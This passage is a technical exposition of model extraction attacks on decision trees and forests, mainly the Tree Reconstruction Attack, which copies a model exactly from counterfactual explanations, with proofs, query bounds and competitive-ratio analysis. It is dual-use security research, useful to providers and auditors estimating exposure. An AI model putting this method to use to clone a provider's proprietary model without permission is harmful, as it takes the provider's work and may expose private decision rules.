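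Labels can identify a Boolean tree exactly if the copier knows a limit on its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. If two trees of depth at most *d* compute different functions, running one after the other gives a combined tree of depth at most 2*d*, and the two disagree on at least one whole leaf of it. That leaf contains at least 1/4^*d* of all inputs. For depth 3, this is 1/64, so if an approximate copy is wrong on fewer than 1/128 of inputs, the target is the only function computed by a tree of that depth that is so close to the copy.

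*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) studies how many labels are needed to reconstruct a tree of depth *d* over *n* features. Any method needs on the order of 2^*d* · log *n* labels. The paper's randomised algorithm uses about 4^*d* + 2^*d* · log *n*, ignoring factors polynomial in *d*. It assigns the features to groups at random and gives all the features in a group the same value. For depth 3, it allows for up to eight relevant features and uses 512 groups, so there is about a 95% chance that no two relevant features share a group. It learns the tree on the groups, then repeatedly halves each relevant group to find the relevant feature. The halving gives an exact answer because the number of features is finite.

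Trees of depth 20 can compute every function of 20 yes/no features, so without the limit on depth, making an exact copy would require a label for each of the 1,048,576 inputs.

### Continuous thresholds and hidden boxes

With a continuous feature, even a tree with a single threshold cannot be copied exactly from labels. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income. After any finite number of queries, a gap remains between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one, and every threshold in that gap fits all the answers. More queries can narrow the gap but never close it.

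A small box is much harder to find than this threshold, because the copier knows where to look for the threshold. For example, a tree might use five features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and refuse everyone outside a box with sides of length 0.1. The space can be divided into 100,000 boxes of this size. As with the single cell on the 20-by-20 grid, every answer may be "refuse" until the copier tries the last box.

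A copier that chooses inputs at random also needs many labels. To hit a region that fills a share *ε* of the space with probability 1 − *δ*, it needs about (1/*ε*) · ln(1/*δ*) labels. For this box, where *ε* = 0.00001, that is about 300,000 labels for a probability of 95%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a learner who chooses which inputs to label can need anywhere from the order of log(1/*ε*) to the order of 1/*ε* labels, depending on the target. For the same *ε*, that range is roughly 17 to 100,000.

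They also tried a label-only attack on trees trained on real data, after sorting continuous values into bins. For each random input, the copier compares its best tree so far with the best alternative that would label this input differently. If the two fit the earlier answers about equally well, it requests the label. Otherwise it requests the label with a smaller probability, and gives any label it receives more weight to compensate. For a tree that predicts income, the attack took 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for PathFinding.

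Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported the copies' accuracy, which does not establish their fidelity to the targets. On the steak survey, the copy was correct on 73.1% of the test cases and the target on 52.1%, so the two disagreed on at least 21% of the cases.

Leaf identifiers make the hidden box much easier to find. A tree can separate the box from the rest of the space with ten thresholds and eleven leaves, and PathFinding would need at most about 2,000 queries to map all the leaves at a precision of 0.00001. A counterfactual oracle returns a point on the edge of the box after a single query about any refused applicant, if the query's region is the whole space.

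The table compares the three kinds of answer for continuous features. The number of queries needed to find a threshold is given for a range of length 1 and a precision of 0.00001.

| Answer | Queries per threshold | Guarantee for a single tree | Guarantee for a forest or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 17, once the copier has an input on each side | Error of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* | The same, usually with more labels |
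| Leaf identifier | 17 | Exact up to the precision of the search, if every leaf has its own identifier and no interval is narrower than that precision | None from the combined vote |
| Counterfactual in a chosen box | 1 | Exact, if the answer "none" is always true | Exact, on the same condition |

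## The Tree Reconstruction Attack step by step

Earlier attacks used counterfactual explanations as training data for a surrogate. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites one that reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries on the Adult income data. TRA instead builds its copy from boxes whose labels the oracle has confirmed, without any training.

### The algorithm

TRA keeps a queue of boxes that it has not finished examining.

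1. Put the whole input space in the queue as one box.
2. Take the first box *E* from the queue and find its centre *x*.
3. Query the oracle with *x* and *E*. The reply contains the label of *x* and, if some input in *E* has a different label, a counterfactual *x′*.
4. If there is a counterfactual, cut *E* at the value in *x′* of each feature that differs between *x* and *x′*. Put the smaller boxes at the end of the queue.
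5. If there is no counterfactual, give the whole of *E* the label of *x*. This box is finished.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The record of the cuts is a decision tree, with a node for each cut and a leaf for each finished box.

TRA adds new boxes to the end of the queue, so it works breadth-first and examines all the larger boxes before the pieces it cuts from them. It would make the same queries if it took the boxes in another order, because how it handles a box depends only on the box and the oracle's reply. But the order matters if the copier may have to stop early and use provisional labels.

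Khouna and colleagues query the centre of the box by default, but they mention corners and random points as alternatives. The centre isn't always a valid input. If a yes/no feature has the values 0 and 1, the centre is at 0.5, so the copier has to query a valid point instead. The proofs below work for any *x* in the box.

When a counterfactual changes one feature, the copier cuts the box in two at that threshold. Sometimes changing the label requires changing more than one feature. Suppose a model with two features between 0 and 1 predicts A if both are at most 0.4, and B otherwise. From the centre (0.5, 0.5), the nearest input with label A is (0.4, 0.4), so the copier learns both thresholds from one reply. It can cut the box at the first threshold and then cut only the lower part at the second, which gives three boxes. Extending both cuts through the whole box would give four. Either way,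 the new boxes fill the old one without overlapping, as the proof requires.

Unlike PathFinding, TRA does not find thresholds by repeated halving, although *Cutpurse* (2026), a paper on another extraction attack, describes TRA as a binary search along the axes.

### An example on the unit square

Khouna and colleagues illustrate TRA on a square with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose the features *x*₁ and *x*₂ range from 0 to 1, and the target predicts A if *x*₂ ≤ 0.4. Otherwise it predicts B if *x*₁ ≤ 0.7 and A if *x*₁ > 0.7. The oracle returns the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance.

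| Query | Box | Centre | Label | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | (0.5, 0.5) | B | (0.5, 0.4) | cut at *x*₂ = 0.4 |
| 2 | *x*₂ ≤ 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2) | A | none | finished, label A |
| 3 | *x*₂ > 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7) | B | just beyond (0.7, 0.7) | cut at *x*₁ = 0.7 |
| 4 | *x*₁ ≤ 0.7 and *x*₂ > 0.4 | (0.35, 0.7) | B | none | finished, label B |
| 5 | *x*₁ > 0.7 and *x*₂ > 0.4 | (0.85, 0.7) | A | none | finished, label A |

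From the first query point, the label changes after a move of 0.1 downwards or a little more than 0.2 to the right, so the oracle returns the nearer point, which is below. The cut puts two boxes in the queue. The lower one is finished after one query. The upper one still contains both labels, and its counterfactual reveals the threshold at 0.7. After the fifth query the queue is empty, and the three finished boxes reproduce the target exactly.

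An oracle that guarantees only local optimality could have answered the first query with the point just beyond (0.7, 0.5). No closer point in that direction has the label A, although (0.5, 0.4) is nearer overall. TRA would then have cut the square at *x*₁ = 0.7. The right-hand part has the label A throughout, so it needs only one query. The left-hand part needs another cut, at *x*₂ = 0.4, which again gives a total of five queries and three boxes. The copy would split first on *x*₁, while the target splits first on *x*₂, but the two trees give every input the same label.

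### Why the copy is exact

At every stage, the queued and finished boxes together cover the input space without overlapping. This is true at the start, when the queue contains the whole space as one box. Later steps keep it true because a cut replaces a box with smaller boxes that fill it exactly, and finishing a box only moves it from the queue to the finished set.

All inputs in a finished box have the same label, because the oracle reported that none is labeled differently from *x*. When the queue is empty, every input lies in exactly one finished box, and the copy gives it the same label as the target.

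This argument holds wherever the counterfactuals lie. Suppose the first reply in the example had been (0.5, 0.1), which has the label A but is far from the boundary. TRA would have cut the square at *x*₂ = 0.1, where the target has no threshold. The copy would have had four boxes instead of three and taken seven queries instead of five, but it would still have been exact.

A false "none" does more damage. If the oracle had missed the counterfactual in the third query, TRA would have labeled everything above 0.4 as B and stopped. The copy would have been wrong wherever *x*₁ > 0.7 and *x*₂ > 0.4, which is 18% of the square.

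Khouna and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested TRA with a simple oracle that can miss counterfactuals. The oracle first searches the training records inside the box, then tries up to 1,000 random points, and moves the first counterfactual it finds towards *x* until that point reaches the boundary. If it finds none, it returns "none". When inputs with a different label fill a thousandth of the box, 1,000 random points have about a 37% chance of missing them all. For decision trees trained on the Adult data, fidelity was close to 100% but did not reach it. Trying more points would make such misses rarer but could not rule them out.

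A truthful "none" requires a proof that the box has only one label, which can be hard for a forest even when the provider has the whole model. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) proved in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that the general problem is NP-hard. They turn a logical formula with *k* clauses into a forest with one tree per clause, where each tree predicts "true" if its clause holds. They add *k* − 1 trees that always predict "false", so a majority for "true" requires all *k* clause trees. If the forest predicts "false" for some input and has no counterfactual anywhere, no assignment of values can satisfy the formula. A fast method for proving "none" would therefore decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

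Solvers can still handle many practical cases. In their main experiments, Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, an oracle that treats the search as an integer programming problem and guarantees the nearest counterfactual. Solving such a problem for every request is slow, so *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts the forest into labelled boxes once, in advance, and stores them in a search index. For forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5, the index returned exact nearest counterfactuals within fractions of a second. It can also handle constraints such as features that must not change. A provider that uses the index to improve its explanations also makes them more useful to someone copying the model.

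### Why the process ends

TRA may never terminate, even if all the oracle's replies are correct. For example, a model with one feature between 0 and 1 might assign label A up to 0.4 and B above. TRA queries 0.5, and the oracle returns 0.2, which has label A. TRA cuts there, and one query finishes the lower part. For the upper part, the oracle returns 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375. Each reply halves the remaining distance to 0.4, so the queue never empties, although every finished box has the correct label.

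TRA cuts only at split levels of the target, because the point *x′* that the oracle returns is a local optimum. Suppose one of the features the oracle changed were not at a split level. The oracle could then move this feature slightly back towards its value in *x* without changing the label. This would bring *x′* closer to *x*, so *x′* would not be a local optimum.

This step assumes that the distance shrinks whenever one feature moves closer to its original value. Straight-line distance and the sum of the absolute changes both have this property. If the distance is the largest single change, the oracle could needlessly change other features by smaller amounts, so it would need an extra rule against this.

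The split levels divide the space into a grid of cells, each with one label. If TRA cuts only at split levels, each of its boxes consists of whole cells, and each cut produces boxes with fewer cells. A box with a single cell has no counterfactual and is finished after one query. Since the number of cells is finite, the process must end.

The simple oracle that Khouna and colleagues tested doesn't always meet this condition, because it moves along a straight line. In the example, a line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.1) meets the boundary at (0.45, 0.4), where only 0.4 is a threshold. If TRA extends both cuts through the whole box, the process still ends, because every new box lies on one side of *x*₂ = 0.4 and so has at least one fewer split level inside it than the old box.

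If every feature has a smallest unit, such as a cent, TRA eventually finishes even with an oracle that doesn't guarantee local optimality, because the number of inputs is finite and each cut separates at least two of them. The number of queries could still be enormous.

### Points exactly on a threshold

In the example, *x*₂ = 0.4 belongs to the lower box and *x*₁ = 0.7 to the left-hand one. The reply to the first query, (0.5, 0.4), has the label A and is a true counterfactual. In the third query, the point (0.7, 0.7) has the label B, like the centre, and the label A begins only beyond it, so there is no nearest counterfactual, as in the loan example. *Counterfactual Maps* avoids this difficulty by defining the distance to a box as the limit that the distances to its inputs approach, here 0.2, even if no input in the box is exactly that far away.

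The copier has to decide which side of the cut includes the threshold value. Khouna and colleagues write every split in their proofs as "at most" the threshold on one side and "greater than" the threshold on the other. If the copier knows the target follows this convention, the lower box always gets the threshold value.

The lender with the three-tree forest does not follow it, because one of its trees approves incomes of at least 40. A copier who assumed that 40 belonged to the lower side would refuse an applicant with an income of exactly 40 and a debt of 14, whom the lender approves. A random sample would almost certainly miss this error, but real applicants may well report round numbers.

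The copier needs no convention for features with a smallest unit. The oracle returns an input that actually has a different label, and the copier makes a cut that separates *x* from *x′*. With a unit of 0.01, the third reply in the example would be (0.71, 0.7), and the new boxes would be *x*₁ < 0.71 and *x*₁ ≥ 0.71. If the copier used *x*₁ ≤ 0.71 for the lower box instead, that box would contain both the counterfactual and the inputs labelled B. The oracle would return the same counterfactual again, the next cut at 0.71 would leave the box unchanged, and TRA would never finish.

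For a continuous feature, the copier can request the label of the returned point. If that label matches the label of *x*, the threshold value belongs to the same side as *x*. Otherwise, it belongs to the other side. This takes up to one extra label per cut, which the query counts below do not include.

### How many queries TRA makes

Suppose the copy ends up with *L* boxes and every counterfactual changed one feature. Each cut replaced one box with two, so it raised the number of boxes by one. Going from one box to *L* took *L* − 1 cuts, each after one query. Confirming the finished boxes took another *L* queries. The total is

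(*L* − 1) + *L* = 2*L* − 1

For the three boxes in the example, this gives five queries. If a counterfactual changes several features, one query can produce more than two boxes, so the attack needs fewer queries for the same *L*. The model that predicts A only when both features are at most 0.4 takes four queries for three boxes, one to find both thresholds and three to confirm the labels. The maximum is therefore 2*L* − 1 queries for a given *L*.

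The copier doesn't know *L* in advance, but the split levels limit it. If feature *i* has *s*ᵢ split levels, they divide its range into *s*ᵢ + 1 intervals. The number of cells in the grid is the product of these numbers over all features. Every finished box contains at least one whole cell, and no two boxes share a cell, so

*L* ≤ (*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1) … (*s*ₘ + 1)

and TRA makes at most twice this product, minus one, queries. Khouna and colleagues get the same number by counting one feature at a time. With three split levels on one feature and two on another, TRA may first need three queries to find the levels on the first feature. These divide the space into four strips. It then has to find the two levels on the second feature again in each strip, which takes eight queries, and to confirm 12 cells. The total is 3 + 8 + 12 = 23, or 2 · 12 − 1.

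For a fixed total of *n* split levels, the product is largest when all *m* features have the same number of levels. This follows from the rule that the geometric mean of a set of positive numbers is never greater than their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of the factors *s*ᵢ + 1 is 1 + *n*/*m*, so their product is at most (1 + *n*/*m*)^*m*. The number of queries is at most

2(1 + *n*/*m*)^*m* − 1

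Features without split levels contribute a factor of one to the product, so they can be left out of *m*, which gives a tighter bound. The table shows the bound for 12 split levels.

| Features with split levels | Levels on each | Most boxes possible | Most queries possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 49 | 97 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 | 249 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 511 |
| 6 | 2 | 729 | 1,457 |
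| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 8,191 |

For a fixed number of features, the bound grows no faster than a power of *n*. It grows exponentially with the number of features if each has the same number of levels.

In one statement of the bound, Khouna and colleagues multiply the numbers *s*ᵢ, but their proof and slides first add one to each. The difference is large when many features have few levels. With ten features and one level on each, the product of the *s*ᵢ is 1, but the grid has 1,024 cells. If neighbouring cells always have different labels, each cell needs its own box, and TRA makes 2,047 queries. An auditor estimating a query limit should use the version that adds one.

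Most targets need fewer boxes than the grid has cells. The order of the cuts also affects how many boxes TRA produces, which matters for the competitive ratio.

### Why forests need no separate algorithm

The proofs above assume only that the target is constant on the cells of a finite grid. Vidal and colleagues prove that forests also have this structure by constructing an equivalent tree. They replace each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on until they have used every tree. All inputs that reach the same leaf of the combined tree have passed through every original tree and received the same answer from each. The vote, or the total in a boosted model, is therefore constant on that leaf.

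Each tree in the three-tree forest has two leaves, so the combined tree has eight leaves. No input can reach two of them, because an income cannot be both at least 40 and below 30. The remaining six merge into the four boxes of the single tree described earlier.

The depth of the combined tree is at most the sum of the depths of the original trees, and Vidal and colleagues describe forests that have no shallower equivalent tree. The number of leaves can grow much faster. Ten trees with eight leaves each could give a combined tree with 8¹⁰ leaves, more than a billion.

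The combined tree is needed only to prove that the guarantee applies, and TRA never has to build it. TRA uses only the forest's final label and cuts only where that label changes. A threshold in one of the trees that never affects the vote requires no queries and doesn't appear in the copy. The copier doesn't need to know how many trees there are and doesn't recover them individually.

The cost therefore depends on the size of an equivalent single tree. Vidal and colleagues calculated the smallest equivalent tree for forests of ten trees, each of depth at most three. The table gives averages over ten forests for each data set. The query column applies the formula 2*L* − 1 to the smallest tree. TRA needs at least this many queries if each counterfactual changes one feature, because it does not search for the smallest tree. The last column gives the size of the tree after Vidal and colleagues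 removed every split with no training records on one side.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree | Queries for that tree | Leaves after removing such splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 23 | 6.4 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 73 | 11.4 |
| FICO | 47.3 | 39.2 | 77 | 12.0 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 338 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 428 | 14.2 |
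| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 1,779 | 23.1 |

The forests have similar numbers of leaves, but the number of queries differs by a factor of almost 80. A provider can't use the number of trees or leaves in its forest to estimate how many queries an exact copy requires. Even within the breast cancer data set, the smallest equivalent tree had 321 leaves for one forest and 1,717 for another.

Many of the leaves in an exact copy come from regions without training records. Some of these regions contain impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, but the forest still labels them and an exact copy has to reproduce those labels. Removing the splits for these regions reduced the tree from 227 leaves to 16 on average over the six data sets. In a similar comparison with trees of minimum depth, it lowered average test accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%.

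## Calculating the competitive ratio

The competitive ratio compares TRA's query count with the offline optimum, which is the number of queries a verifier needs if it already knows the target. TRA makes at most 2*P* − 1 queries, where *P* = ∏ᵢ(*s*ᵢ + 1) is the number of cells in the grid of split levels.

Khouna and colleagues have published two versions of this ratio. The denominator is 2*n* + 1 in their July 2025 paper and *n* + 1 in their October 2025 slides, where *n* is the total number of split levels. For large *n*, the second ratio is almost twice the first.

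### The numerator

The July paper writes the numerator as a long sum:

∑ *s*ᵢ (*s*₁ + 1) … (*s*ᵢ₋₁ + 1) + (*s*₁ + 1) … (*s*ₘ + 1)

The first part counts the queries that find the split levels on each feature in turn, and the second counts those that confirm the cells.

Let *P*ᵢ be the product for the first *i* features, with *P*₀ = 1. Because *s*ᵢ is (*s*ᵢ + 1) − 1, each term of the first part is a difference of two neighbouring products:

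*s*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ₋₁ = *P*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ₋₁

Adding these differences cancels every product except the first and the last. The first part is then *P* − 1, and the whole numerator is (*P* − 1) + *P* = 2*P* − 1, as in the slides.

One line of the July proof gives the count for two features as *s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + 1. This equals *P*, so it covers only the confirmations. For three levels on one feature and two on the other, it gives 12 instead of 23.

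### The denominator

The July paper considers a tree with a single branch, in which every node has a leaf on at least one side. Khouna and colleagues argue that even an algorithm that knows this tree needs one query for each of the *n* splits and one for each of the *n* + 1 leaves, for a total of 2*n* + 1.

A verifier can skip the queries that find the splits. Suppose a lender approves incomes of at least 40 and refuses all others. One answer of "none" confirms that everyone below 40 is refused, and another confirms that everyone else is approved. The threshold at 40 follows from these two answers, so the verifier doesn't need a third query to find it.

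The same reasoning works for any tree in which each split level appears in only one node. If the tree has *n* nodes, it has *n* + 1 leaves, because each node turns one box into two. One query per leaf is enough. The loan tree has three split levels and four leaves, and its certificate has four queries.

For some trees, no smaller certificate exists. If every leaf has a different label, each of the *n* + 1 labels needs its own query, because a query about *x* can confirm a region only for the label of *x*.

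It is harder to determine whether *n* + 1 is the minimum for every target. It is the minimum if the boxes in the certificate are the leaves of a tree, because each cut adds one box and at most one new split level. But a certificate can contain boxes that no series of cuts would produce. For example, five boxes can form a pinwheel, with one in the middle of a square and four around it, so that any cut across the whole square goes through one of them. If all five have different labels, a verifier needs five queries, while the smallest tree has six leaves. The pinwheel has four split levels, so the minimum is still *n* + 1.

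The slides state the new ratio without proving that every other arrangement, including those with overlapping boxes, has a certificate of size at least *n* + 1. The claim that TRA never does worse than the formula depends on this, but the claim that some targets are as bad as the formula doesn't, because the size of their certificates is known.

With the new denominator, the ratio is

(2*P* − 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ (2(1 + *n*/*m*)^*m* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

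where *m* is the number of features.

An example with one feature shows how much the correction matters. TRA makes 2*n* + 1 queries to copy a target with *n* levels, so the older formula gives a ratio of exactly 1, as if no query were wasted. The verifier needs only *n* + 1 queries, so the correct ratio is just under 2. TRA uses almost half of its queries to find thresholds that the verifier already knows.

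### A target with the least useful split first

With more than one feature, TRA can lose much more than a factor of two. Suppose a target on the unit square predicts C if *x*₂ > 0.8. Otherwise it predicts A if *x*₁ ≤ 0.6 and B if *x*₁ > 0.6. TRA copies it as follows:

| Query | Box | Centre | Label | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | (0.5, 0.5) | A | just beyond (0.6, 0.5) | cut at *x*₁ = 0.6 |
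| 2 | *x*₁ ≤ 0.6 | (0.3, 0.5) | A | just beyond (0.3, 0.8) | cut at *x*₂ = 0.8 |
| 3 | *x*₁ > 0.6 | (0.8, 0.5) | B | just beyond (0.8, 0.8) | cut at *x*₂ = 0.8 |
| 4 to 7 | the four pieces | their centres | A, C, B, C | none | finished |

A verifier needs three queries, one for the strip at the top and one for each of the two boxes below it. The ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33. With the older denominator it would be 7/5.

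The level at 0.6 matters only below 0.8, but TRA finds it first and extends the cut to the top of the square. This splits the strip labelled C in two, so TRA has to find the level at 0.8 twice and confirm the strip twice. If it had found 0.8 first, five queries would have been enough.

Khouna and colleagues build larger examples on the same principle. Their tree has a single branch, which starts with the splits on the last feature and ends with those on the first. They spread the levels on the first feature evenly across its range and put the levels on every other feature in the upper half of that feature's range. As long as a box contains levels on an earlier feature, its centre is at least as close to one of them as to any level on a later feature. TRA therefore finds the levels in the reverse of the tree's order, with the adversary breaking any ties.

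With five levels on each of two features, TRA starts with five cuts on the first feature, which give six columns. Each column contains all five levels on the second feature, so TRA makes another 30 cuts. It then confirms 36 cells, making 71 queries in total. A verifier needs 11 queries, five for the strips at the top and six for the boxes in the bottom strip. Of TRA's 35 cuts, 25 are at a level it has already found in another column.

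### Why a chessboard has a small ratio

A more complicated target can have a smaller ratio. TRA needs seven queries for a 2 × 2 chessboard, as many as for the target above, but a verifier now has to confirm each of the four cells separately, so the ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.75.

On any chessboard with *P* cells, TRA makes 2*P* − 1 queries and the verifier makes *P*, so the ratio is

(2*P* − 1) / *P* = 2 − 1/*P*

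This ratio is always less than 2. It has the same form as the best ratio for the ski-rental problem, and for a similar reason. The copier uses queries once to find a cell and again to confirm it.

TRA rediscovers split levels as often on a chessboard as on the single-branch tree. On a 6 × 6 chessboard it also makes 71 queries, 25 of them for levels it has already found in another column. But on the chessboard the verifier also has to confirm each of the 36 cells separately. Rediscovery raises the ratio only if the verifier can confirm several cells at once.

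The table compares the two kinds of target for ten split levels, distributed over different numbers of features.

| Split levels | TRA's queries | Certificate for the single-branch tree | Ratio | Certificate for the chessboard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on one feature | 21 | 11 | 1.91 | 11 | 1.91 |
| 5 on each of 2 features | 71 | 11 | 6.45 | 36 | 1.97 |
| 2 on each of 5 features | 485 | 11 | 44.1 | 243 | 1.996 |
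| 1 on each of 10 features | 2,047 | 11 | 186 | 1,024 | 1.999 |

The number of queries the verifier needs for the single-branch tree depends only on the number of levels, while the number TRA needs also depends on how many features those levels are spread across. With one level on each of 20 features, TRA may need 2,097,151 queries and the verifier 21, a ratio of almost 100,000.

With the number of features fixed, more levels also raise the ratio. For two features with *k* levels each, the ratio is roughly *k* + 1.5. An algorithm is *constant-competitive* if its ratio stays below some fixed number for all targets. TRA is constant-competitive for targets with one feature, but not with two or more.

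### Models with only two labels

The highest ratios require more labels than many models have. In the example on the unit square, the strip at the top had its own label. If a lender can only approve or refuse, the strip must share its label with one of the boxes below. One half of the square then has a single label after the first cut, and TRA finishes after five queries instead of seven, while the verifier still needs three.

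For a two-label model with one split level on each of two features, the worst target is therefore the chessboard, with a ratio of 1.75. The published formula gives 2.33. Khouna and colleagues use three labels in their two-feature example.

For TRA to separate all *P* cells of the single-branch tree, the first strip cut off by a level on a later feature must have a different label from everything in the part that remains. The tree therefore needs at least one more label than it has features with split levels, so 20 such features require at least 21 labels.

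Suppose instead that "approve" and "refuse" alternate along a branch with one level on each of *m* features. TRA's first cut leaves two parts. In one, all of the other *m* − 1 levels can still change the label. In the other, the next level has the same label on both sides, so TRA never finds it, and only *m* − 2 levels matter. The number of boxes for *m* features is therefore the sum of the numbers for *m* − 1 and *m* − 2 features. This gives the Fibonacci numbers, starting with 2 boxes for one feature, then 3, 5 and 8.

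For 20 features there are 17,711 boxes, which take 35,421 queries. The verifier still needs only 21 queries, so the ratio is about 1,687. This is a sixtieth of the ratio for 21 labels, but it still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 for each additional feature. With few features, having only two labels makes less difference. For example, with five levels on each of two features and alternating labels, TRA makes 65 queries instead of 71.

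### The lower bound for divide-and-conquer methods

Khouna and colleagues argue that no choice of query points, whether at the centre of each box or elsewhere, would improve the competitive ratio. Their claim covers every *pure divide-and-conquer* algorithm, which they define as any that uses counterfactuals to divide the input space and then treats each part in the same way until it contains no more counterfactuals.

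The proof uses an adversary who fixes the target only as the algorithm makes its queries. If there are two features with one level each and the algorithm first queries (*q*₁, *q*₂), the adversary places the first feature's level slightly above *q*₁ and the second's a little farther above *q*₂. The nearest counterfactual then changes the first feature. The cut on that feature leaves the second feature's level in both halves, and the algorithm needs seven queries wherever its first query was.

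For more levels, the proof proceeds by induction. The adversary again answers the first query with a nearby level on the first feature and makes it the last split in the tree. Suppose *a* other levels on this feature are in one half and *b* in the other, so that *a* + *b* + 1 = *s*₁. Both halves contain all the levels on the other features. If *R* is the product of (*s*ᵢ + 1) over those features, the induction hypothesis says that the halves need at least 2(*a* + 1)*R* − 1 and 2(*b* + 1)*R* − 1 queries. With the first query, the total is

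1 + 2(*a* + 1)*R* − 1 + 2(*b* + 1)*R* − 1 = 2(*s*₁ + 1)*R* − 1 = 2*P* − 1

The arithmetic is correct. The induction can start from a box with no levels, which takes one query. Starting there also covers boxes with levels on only one feature, which the paper omits because it starts from two features.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis applies to each half separately, but the halves must share their levels on the other features. A level that traps the algorithm in the left half may not trap it in the right half if the algorithm queries a different height there. The adversary can't choose new levels for the right half, because the target would then have more than *n* levels and the verifier would also need more queries.

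The difficulty disappears if the algorithm always queries the centre or always queries the same corner. After a cut on the first feature, both halves have the same limits on all other features, so the algorithm queries both halves at the same height, and the same levels trap it in both.

Two features are enough for the adversary to defeat any choice of query points. It answers the first *s*₁ queries with levels on the first feature, in whichever boxes the algorithm chooses, and makes each level matter only at the height of its query. It reveals the levels on the second feature only after these queries, so the algorithm has to find all *s*₂ levels in each of *s*₁ + 1 columns. The verifier needs only *n* + 1 queries, one for each of the *s*₂ + 1 strips and one for each level on the first feature.

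With three or more features, this repair is not enough. The algorithm learns the levels on the second feature in one column while those on the third are still unknown. In the next column, it can query a point far from the known levels, so that a level on the third feature may be nearer. The published induction does not rule out an algorithm doing better this way. However, the bound holds for any number of features under TRA's rule of querying the centre.

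### What other algorithms could do

The bound does not apply to algorithms that reuse a split level found in another box. A pure divide-and-conquer algorithm cuts a box only at a level given by a counterfactual from that box. After finding a level at 0.8 in one column, it makes another query in the next column to find the same level again. An algorithm that reuses levels could instead cut the next column at 0.8 immediately, or go back to the whole space and test whether everything above 0.8 has one label.

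Such tests can save a huge number of queries. Take the single-branch tree with one level on each of 20 features and 21 labels. A copier could proceed as follows:

1. Follow one path of cuts, always continuing with just one of the two parts. After 20 queries, the copier knows all 20 levels.
2. Return to the whole space. For each level, query the part above it and the part below it until one of them has no counterfactual. This part is a leaf, and finding it takes at most 40 queries.
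3. Repeat the test in the remaining part with the other 19 levels, then with 18, and so on.

The tests take at most 40 + 38 + … + 2 = 420 queries, so the total is at most 440, compared with 2,097,151 for TRA. If the target has more than one branch, the copier will eventually find no leaf in step 2. It can then run TRA on the part that remains, having used at most 440 extra queries.

This method handles one family of bad targets, but an adversary could design others that are bad for it, so it does not establish a lower competitive ratio over all targets. It does show that the large numbers in the formula describe only one way of copying a tree, so a provider cannot assume that every copier must make 2*P* − 1 queries, even for the worst target.

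In their conclusion, Khouna and colleagues suggest that the worst cases might be avoided by changing the order of the queue during the attack or by exploring the space in a completely different way. The order alone does not affect TRA's total number of queries, so changing it could help only if the algorithm also used what it had learned in one box to choose its queries or cuts in another.

### Applying the ratio to one model

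The formula gives the worst case over all targets with the same numbers of split levels, and a particular model may be much easier to copy. The three-tree forest has two levels on income and one on debt, so *P* is 6 and the formula gives a maximum of 11 queries against four, a ratio of 2.75. But if each counterfactual changes one feature, TRA ends up with four boxes whichever level it finds first, so it makes seven queries and the ratio is 1.75.

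If TRA divides a model into *L* boxes and the model's smallest certificate has *K* queries, the ratio is at most (2*L* − 1)/*K*. This is just under twice *L*/*K*, the factor by which TRA's division is finer than necessary. The provider can find *L* by running TRA on the model. The exact value of *K* is hard to calculate, but any division of the space into boxes with one label each gives an upper limit on *K*.

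The provider may also overestimate *P* by counting thresholds that never affect a forest's vote. The formula's limit on the number of queries is then higher than necessary, but still valid.

A real model, unlike the adversary's target, also does not change in response to the queries. This matters if the copier chooses query points at random. In the example with levels at 0.6 and 0.8, a first query at the centre always leads to seven queries. A first query at a random point in the square has a 54% chance of finding the level at 0.6, which leads to seven queries, and a 46% chance of finding the level at 0.8, which leads to five. The average is 6.08 queries, so the expected ratio for this target is about 2.03 instead of 2.33. The proof for divide-and-conquer algorithms does not account for this advantage because its adversary sees each query before placing the nearest level.

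Other measures give a very different assessment of the same algorithm. Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen list the competitive ratio alongside several alternatives, including the *max/max ratio*, which is the algorithm's highest cost on any input of a given size divided by the highest optimal cost on any input of that size. The two highest costs may come from different inputs.

For model extraction, the size of the input could be the number of split levels on each feature. The most queries TRA can make is then 2*P* − 1, and the most the verifier can need is *P*, for the chessboard. The max/max ratio is therefore 2 − 1/*P*, which is less than 2 even for 20 features with one level each, where the competitive ratio is almost 100,000. By the max/max ratio, TRA is close to the best possible on the hardest targets, but the competitive ratio shows how many queries it can waste on a target that would be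 easy to verify.

The provider can't tell from either ratio what a copy would cost. If a query with a counterfactual cost as much as a prediction did at Google's minimum price in 2016, the 2,097,151 queries for the single-branch tree would cost about $1,049. A chessboard with ten levels on each of six features has 1,771,561 cells and would take 3,543,121 queries. Its competitive ratio is less than 2, but copying it would cost more than copying the tree, about $1,772.

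## Stopping before the reconstruction is complete

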